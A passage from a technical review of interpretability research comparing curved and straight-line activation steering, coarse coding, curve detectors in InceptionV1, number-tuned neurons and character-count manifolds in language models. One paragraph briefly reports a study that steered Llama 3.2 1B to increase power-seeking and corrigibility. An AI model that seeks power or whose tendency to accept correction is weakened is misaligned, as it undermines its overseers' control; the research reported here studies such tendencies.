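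To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the model's activity with 50 successive points, either along the curve or along a straight line between the same two ends. At each point, they measured how far the output probabilities were from the curve of natural outputs, and they added up these distances over the whole path:

| Answers | Along the curve | Along a straight line |
|---|---|---|
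| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

On average, steering along the straight path produced outputs 2.8 times as far from natural ones as steering along the curve did. Steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer on the way. On the straight path, probability jumped between answers that were not neighbours, and unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day.

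Wurgaft and colleagues also worked backwards, choosing a sequence of natural outputs and searching for activity that would produce it. They did not require the activity to follow the curve, but the activity they found lay closer to the curve than a straight line did. The *R*² was 0.77 for weekdays, compared with 0.42 for the line, and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.24.

This is good evidence that the model encodes the order of the values, since if the detectors were unrelated, there would be no reason for Tuesday to come between Monday and Wednesday. It is weaker evidence that the variable is continuous. The curve passes through the average activity for every answer, so we would expect natural outputs at those points. A table that blends neighbouring entries would also move smoothly from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. The comparison also doesn't test dictionary features directly, because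 the straight path runs between two averages rather than along any one feature.

Sarfati and colleagues compared the same two kinds of path for a quantity with many more possible values. They steered the model's predictions from a mean of 300 towards a mean of 500, while trying to keep the standard deviation at 100. A straight path towards the activity for 700 shifted the mean but also made the predictions much more spread out. Following the curve kept the spread close to its target. They also steered with linear probes instead of average activity. A single probe direction again distorted the spread, while a path that changed direction along the curve preserved it, but only for means between about 300 and 500. They plotted these results without giving a summary effect size, so the results can't be compared directly with the 2.8-fold difference above.

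Steering along a curved path does not always work better than steering along a straight line. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested four behavioural tendencies, which have no obvious numerical scale. In Llama 3.2 1B, curved steering increased power-seeking by 47%, compared with 14% for linear steering. Linear steering did slightly better on corrigibility, the tendency to accept correction, which it increased by 21%. The advantage of a curve presumably depends on how much the activity bends between the two ends, because over a short enough stretch the curve and the straight line are almost the same.

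A study of a robot-control model comes closer to comparing the two kinds of feature. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) trained ordinary sparse autoencoders and also dictionaries made of blocks. A block is a group of three directions that turn on and off together, so its three strengths can describe a position on a curve or surface. The model, MolmoAct2, received an instruction to pick up one of two objects. The researchers edited features to make it reach for the other object, then tested the same edits on 52 new combinations of scene and instruction. They scored each edit by how much it reproduced of the effect of replacing the activity itself:

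| Where they edited | Ordinary features | Score | Blocks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The object's name | 3.50 | 81.9% | 2.15 | 83.8% |
| The image | 36.25 | 97.3% | 20.40 | 84.6% |
| The action readout | 1.00 | 98.2% | 1.00 | 99.7% |

At the action readout, one ordinary feature worked almost as well as one block, so the choice of description made little difference. At the image, steering took fewer blocks than features, but 20.40 blocks contain about 61 directions, so the ordinary features used fewer directions and still had a larger effect. This counts against a general claim that features must steer badly because they break a continuous shape into pieces. It doesn't show that the image features are separate detectors, since a large group of them can move activity along a curve together.

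An edit that works in one context may have a different effect in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) points out that a feature can make a coherent causal contribution without pushing the model's output in the same direction every time. A fair comparison between a feature and a curve would need to use the same model and quantity, repeat the edits in many contexts, and limit both methods to changes of the same size. The language-model experiments on weekdays, ages and random numbers compared the curve with a straight path or a probe, not with a dictionary feature.

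### When the descriptions agree

One can state the condition for agreement exactly. Let **a** be any pattern that occurs, x̂ the value that a readout assigns to it, and **g**(x̂) the point on the curve for that value. If *F* is the effect of a pattern on the rest of the network, the variable description loses nothing when

*F*(**a**) = *F*(**g**(x̂))

for every such pattern. The activity does not have to lie exactly on the curve, as long as the rest of the network responds as if it did.

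The two descriptions predict approximately the same behaviour when one item is present, the noise is small and later units need similar effects from neighbouring values. Their predictions differ when two items are present and the network responds to both, unless the continuous description includes a second value. They also differ when uncertainty changes the output and the continuous description has no variable for it. In the substitution experiments on character counts, the predictions agree almost by design, because the experiments keep the activity near the curve it normally follows as the count changes. Raising a single feature far beyond its normal strength usually makes the predictions differ.

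The two descriptions can still predict the same behaviour when detectors are damaged. In the simplified colliculus, silencing the 10° cell turns a 12° saccade into a single saccade of 12.7°. The population now represents the wrong value, but as long as the rest of the brain uses only the average, that value is enough to predict the movement.

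## Whether the precedent carries over to extracted features

Hinton and colleagues worked out the precision of a coarse code for units they had laid out themselves over a plane they had chosen. An analyst who finds ten overlapping features in a language model has only directions that a dictionary produced, and has to work out which quantity they cover. That quantity may have only one dimension, in which case the 1986 argument for large receptive fields does not apply. Any of these differences could limit the analogy or break it.

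### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

The closest modern parallel is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014. Its developers trained it to sort photographs into categories and did not design any unit to measure anything. Even so, *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) described ten neurons in layer 3b that each respond to curved lines of a particular orientation. Orientation here covers a full 360°, because a curve that bulges upwards differs from one that bulges downwards.

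Each neuron has a roughly bell-shaped tuning curve. In the most closely studied neuron, the response falls to about zero when a curve in the image is 45° away from the preferred orientation. Beyond that the response is negative, and the network replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron responds to a range of about 90°. If the other nine neurons are similar, a typical curve in an image activates 10 × 90/360, or 2.5, of them. This is close to the two or three count features active at a time in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

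The ten neurons do not cover the circle evenly. They leave two large gaps and some smaller ones, which "double curve" neurons help to fill. Each of these responds to two very different orientations, so its activity alone doesn't show which one is present. Suppose one orientation lies in a gap and the other has an ordinary detector. If the double curve neuron is active and the ordinary detector is silent, the curve must have the orientation in the gap. Coarse codes work this way, although nobody designed these receptive fields to form one.

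There is also evidence that the network uses such neurons. InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four successive layers, and those in layer 3a help build those in 3b. In a sequel, *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team worked out the algorithm from the network's weights and wrote a small network by hand that followed it. The handmade curve neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the natural ones did. This is good evidence about how the network produces its detectors in 3b, but weaker evidence about whether later layers use the detectors' joint activity as an orientation or use each detector separately.

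*High-Low Frequency Detectors* describes another family of neurons in the same network, which respond where a fine pattern meets a coarse one. Each prefers a limited range of orientations, and together they span 360°, as the curve detectors do.

### Dictionary features for the same curves

Neurons and extracted features can now be compared for one quantity, curve orientation, in InceptionV1. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers. Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations between those the known neurons detect.

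The autoencoder split one double curve neuron mainly into three features. Two each detected a single curve, and the third still detected both. Gorton suspected that the third was an autoencoder error, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose. The detectors found therefore depended partly on the sparsity penalty, though they changed in a consistent direction. Gorton called the work "a very early report" and presented its results as examples.

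A list of neurons and a list of features can thus give different counts of the network's curve detectors. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) argues that both lists give a "fractured view" of one shape. Its dictionary is made of blocks, each of which can hold several directions. A single block stayed active for every orientation and reconstructed the whole curve of activity. This supports describing the population as encoding a continuous variable, but a block is also something an analyst extracts, and finding one does not make the neurons any less real.

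The division into neurons matters to the computation because the network sets negative values to zero separately for each neuron. If two neurons have the values 1 and −1, this step changes them to 1 and 0. If the network's units lay along axes rotated by 45°, the same point in activation space would have the coordinates 1.41 and 0, and the step would change nothing. Two populations can therefore trace the same curve, as the three direction units showed, and still pass on different information after each unit sets its negative values to zero.

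There is no such reason to count a dictionary feature as a working part. The character-count features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are directions in a vector that the model's layers read from and add to, and the model does not apply a separate cut-off along each direction. The model's units and weights implement both the ten features and the curve, which may therefore be abstractions from the same activity, with neither implementing the other.

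The precedent is therefore narrower, but it still holds. InceptionV1 shows that training can produce real, broadly tuned detectors that together cover a quantity. To extend the levels view to dictionary features, an analyst would have to show that those features correspond to something the network processes separately, or else look for the detectors among its neurons.

### Bell-shaped neurons in language models

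Language models also have neurons, in blocks where each unit applies its own nonlinear step. Some of these neurons have bell-shaped tuning curves for numbers. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 17 models from five families the phrase "The number is" followed by a number from 1 to 40, and recorded the neurons' responses.

Whether they found bell-shaped responses depended on how they chose the neurons. When they ranked neurons by linear correlation with the number, none of the top neurons in any model had a bell-shaped response. This is expected, because a neuron with activities of 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 for the numbers 1 to 5 has a correlation of exactly zero with the number, even though its activity carries a good deal of information about the number.

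They then ranked neurons by how well a quadratic curve, which can rise and fall again, predicted responses to numbers left out of the fit. By this method, every model had bell-shaped neurons, with hundreds to thousands among all its well-tuned ones. Their share of the 30 best-fitting neurons varied widely. To check that the neurons were not just detecting particular digits, Wu and colleagues also compared each bell-shaped neuron's tuning for digits ("17") with its tuning for words ("seventeen"):

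| Model | Bell-shaped share of the top 30 | Correlation between digit and word tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | 0.69 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 40% | 0.70 |
| Phi-4 | 27% | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 23% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0% | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 10% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0% | 0.01 |

The correlations are averages over all the well-tuned bell-shaped neurons in a model. For randomly chosen neurons in the Llama, Phi and Mistral models, the correlation was already between 0.30 and 0.51, so the improvement over them is sometimes modest. In the clearest example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B peaked near 18, and its two tuning curves had a correlation of 0.96.

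The exact shares depend on cut-offs that Wu and colleagues chose, and their method favours broad humps. A quadratic curve fits poorly when a neuron responds only to numbers from 16 to 18, so the results don't show how common narrow detectors are. Wu and colleagues also measured the number neurons' tuning but didn't test how those neurons affect the output. In a separate experiment on concepts such as Paris, holding the most selective neuron at a fixed activity degraded the output without producing the concept, whereas a direction across many neurons did produce it. Number neurons may be similar, but their tuning curves aren't enough to tell.

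Two other studies used methods that would hide bell-shaped tuning. In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) recorded neuron activity in Llama 3.3 70B while it wrote out repeated items. They picked the 500 neurons whose activity had the strongest positive correlation with the number of items so far, and the 500 with the strongest negative correlation. When the model was told to count only "in its mind", the first group's average activity rose and the second group's fell. These neurons resemble the ramp-shaped ones that control eye position, but a neuron that peaked in the middle of the sequence could not have qualified for either group.

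*The Other Mind* (2025) plotted the average response to the years 1525 to 2524 across the 1,000 neurons most selective for years over plain numbers. If those neurons had bell-shaped response curves with evenly spread peaks, the average would be nearly flat and wouldn't show the individual peaks.

So language models contain physical units of the kind the precedent describes. For numbers, we still lack evidence that later layers combine these units into a value.

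### Inferring the quantity

In a trained network, researchers have to hypothesize which continuous quantity the features encode. Even when the hypothesis is well chosen, collecting evidence for it takes some work, as it did for the curve detectors.

Cammarata and colleagues labelled more than 800 photographs by hand and compared the labels with one neuron's activity. They also drew artificial curves, which let them vary orientation and radius separately. The most effective curves raised a neuron's activity up to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. Brightness, texture and colour had little effect on the neurons, whereas edge strength affected the operators Walters tested. But the neurons responded to a wider range of orientations when a curve was tighter, because a tighter curve contains more orientations. Some barely visible changes in a drawing also shifted a neuron's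 activity by several standard deviations, so the tuning is less smooth than a bell shape suggests.

A neuron in the next layer, 4a, is a reason for caution. It looks like a detector for upward-facing curves, except that it also responds at two other angles without an obvious explanation. Photographs showed that it detects the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. An orderly tuning curve for orientation would have been evidence about this neuron, but orientation was not the best description of what it detects.

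Numbers pose the same problem in language models. Wu and colleagues cite evidence for a logarithmically compressed number line, on which 10 is as far from 20 as 20 is from 40. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) cites one work whose title reports that models encode numbers by their digits in base 10, and another whose title reports that they encode the value of numbers linearly. These findings could all be partly right, since a model might use several codes. But analysts who assume different codes will look for different detectors.

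### The counting curve in open models

The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is one of the better-supported quantities, but outsiders cannot inspect that model. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a self-published report from the company T-Tech, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) tried to reproduce the result in seven models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and searched the models' activity for the number of characters since the last line break.

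For each model, they trained a linear probe on every layer and kept the best. They then averaged the activity for each position and measured how much of the variation among these averages lay in three directions:

| Model | Best layer | Probe's *R*² | Variation in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
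| Pythia 160M | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia 410M | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The results broadly matched the precedent. In the models with good probes, the averages formed a smooth curve with the positions in order. Public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B contained features with hill-shaped responses to position, including one that peaked near position 62 and another near 69. The peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features were spread over almost the whole line. The directions of the selected features also preserved most of the curve in these two models.

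The open models differed from Claude 3.5 Haiku in several details. Haiku's probe had an *R*² of 0.985 in an early layer, whereas none of the open models did best in its first two layers. About three directions were enough to capture the averaged activity in most open models, compared with six in Haiku. The open models' probes were also much less precise. If positions are evenly spread from 0 to 149, an *R*² of 0.868 leaves a typical error of about 16 characters, and 0.491 leaves about 31. Averages can be misleading, as in Gemma 3 4B, where the averaged activity lies almost entirely in three directions but the probe locates individual tokens poorly.

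GPT-2 was poor at predicting line breaks. Its largest version got only 19.7% right, while the much smaller Pythia 410M got 63.8%. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that training data matter more than size. Their evidence about the models' internals is correlational, so it supports the claim that the curve exists in open models, but not that those models use it.

Their setup also leaves it unclear which quantity the features track. Every line wraps at 150 characters, so the number of characters so far and the number remaining always add up to 150. A feature that peaks 62 characters into the line therefore also peaks with 88 characters to go. Gurnee and colleagues separated the two quantities by varying the line width, and they found different features for each. Repeating the tests on the open models at several widths would show whether the hill-shaped features keep peaking at the same count or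 their peaks move with the end of the line.

Sinii and Balagansky also compared the features' tuning curves with automatic labels, which a language model typically writes after reading passages that activate a feature. The labels often sounded plausible but missed the feature's role in tracking position, probably in part because it is hard to tell from a short passage how far along a line its words originally stood. An analyst who relied on such labels could list every position feature in the dictionary without noticing that they belonged together.

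An earlier draft, HarmlessAI's *Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (2026), adds little. Its summary breaks off partway through the sentence introducing its result. The draft is also probably not an independent attempt, because the T-Tech report links to the account that hosts it.

The precedent is also more limited for extracted features because the quantity they encode has to be inferred. Once the quantity is known, the mathematics of coarse coding applies whether the code was designed or learned. But the mathematics can't be used to identify the quantity, and overlapping tuning curves are weak evidence for one quantity when a related one would give equally tidy curves. The precedent would fail altogether only if no quantity, or small set of quantities, explained how the detectors respond.

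### Why detectors are broad in one dimension

Coarse coding's saving in units cannot explain why the character count features are broad, because a character count has only one dimension. The orientation of a curve also has one dimension. Curves differ in radius too, but the ten curve detectors in InceptionV1 tolerate a wide range of radii and differ mainly in their preferred orientation.

The detectors may be broad partly because a few of them have to cover the whole range. Ten detectors spread evenly over 150 counts would be 15 counts apart, and ten spread around a circle would be 36° apart, so each must be fairly broad or some values will activate nothing. Coverage doesn't explain why there are so few detectors. For dictionary features, the number may partly depend on the dictionary's size, as in the circle experiments of Michaud and colleagues, though the count features seemed less sensitive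 to it.

Gurnee and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that many values share a few dimensions, so their directions must overlap. One can see the effect by extending the earlier example of points around a circle to *D* equally weighted dimensions, where *D* is odd. The similarity between two points first falls to zero when they are 360°/*D* apart. If 150 values are evenly spaced around the circle, neighbours are 2.4° apart, which gives:

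| Dimensions | Angle at which similarity reaches zero | Distance in values |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120° | 50 |
| 5 | 72° | 30 |
| 15 | 24° | 10 |
| 75 | 4.8° | 2 |

In five dimensions, a detector that measures activity along the direction for one value therefore also responds to values up to about 30 away. A threshold can cut off its weaker responses, which may be why the real features respond to narrower ranges. One feature in Haiku, for instance, responds to counts from about 35 to 55.

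Coarse coding, as described in 1986, reduced the number of units needed, while this arrangement reduces the number of dimensions but loses some precision. Gurnee and colleagues note that their probes' typical error is consistent with the features' wide receptive fields. They also note that Gorton had seen similar ripples in InceptionV1's curve features, which suggests that sharing dimensions affects more than the representation of character counts.

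So the precedent's economic argument fails for these features, but its claim about precision still holds, because that claim does not depend on why the detectors are broad. The evidence for the sharing explanation still comes mainly from simplified models that produce the right patterns. The explanation also predicts that, other things being equal, a model that fits its counting curve into three dimensions should have broader position features than one that uses six. This could be tested on the open models.
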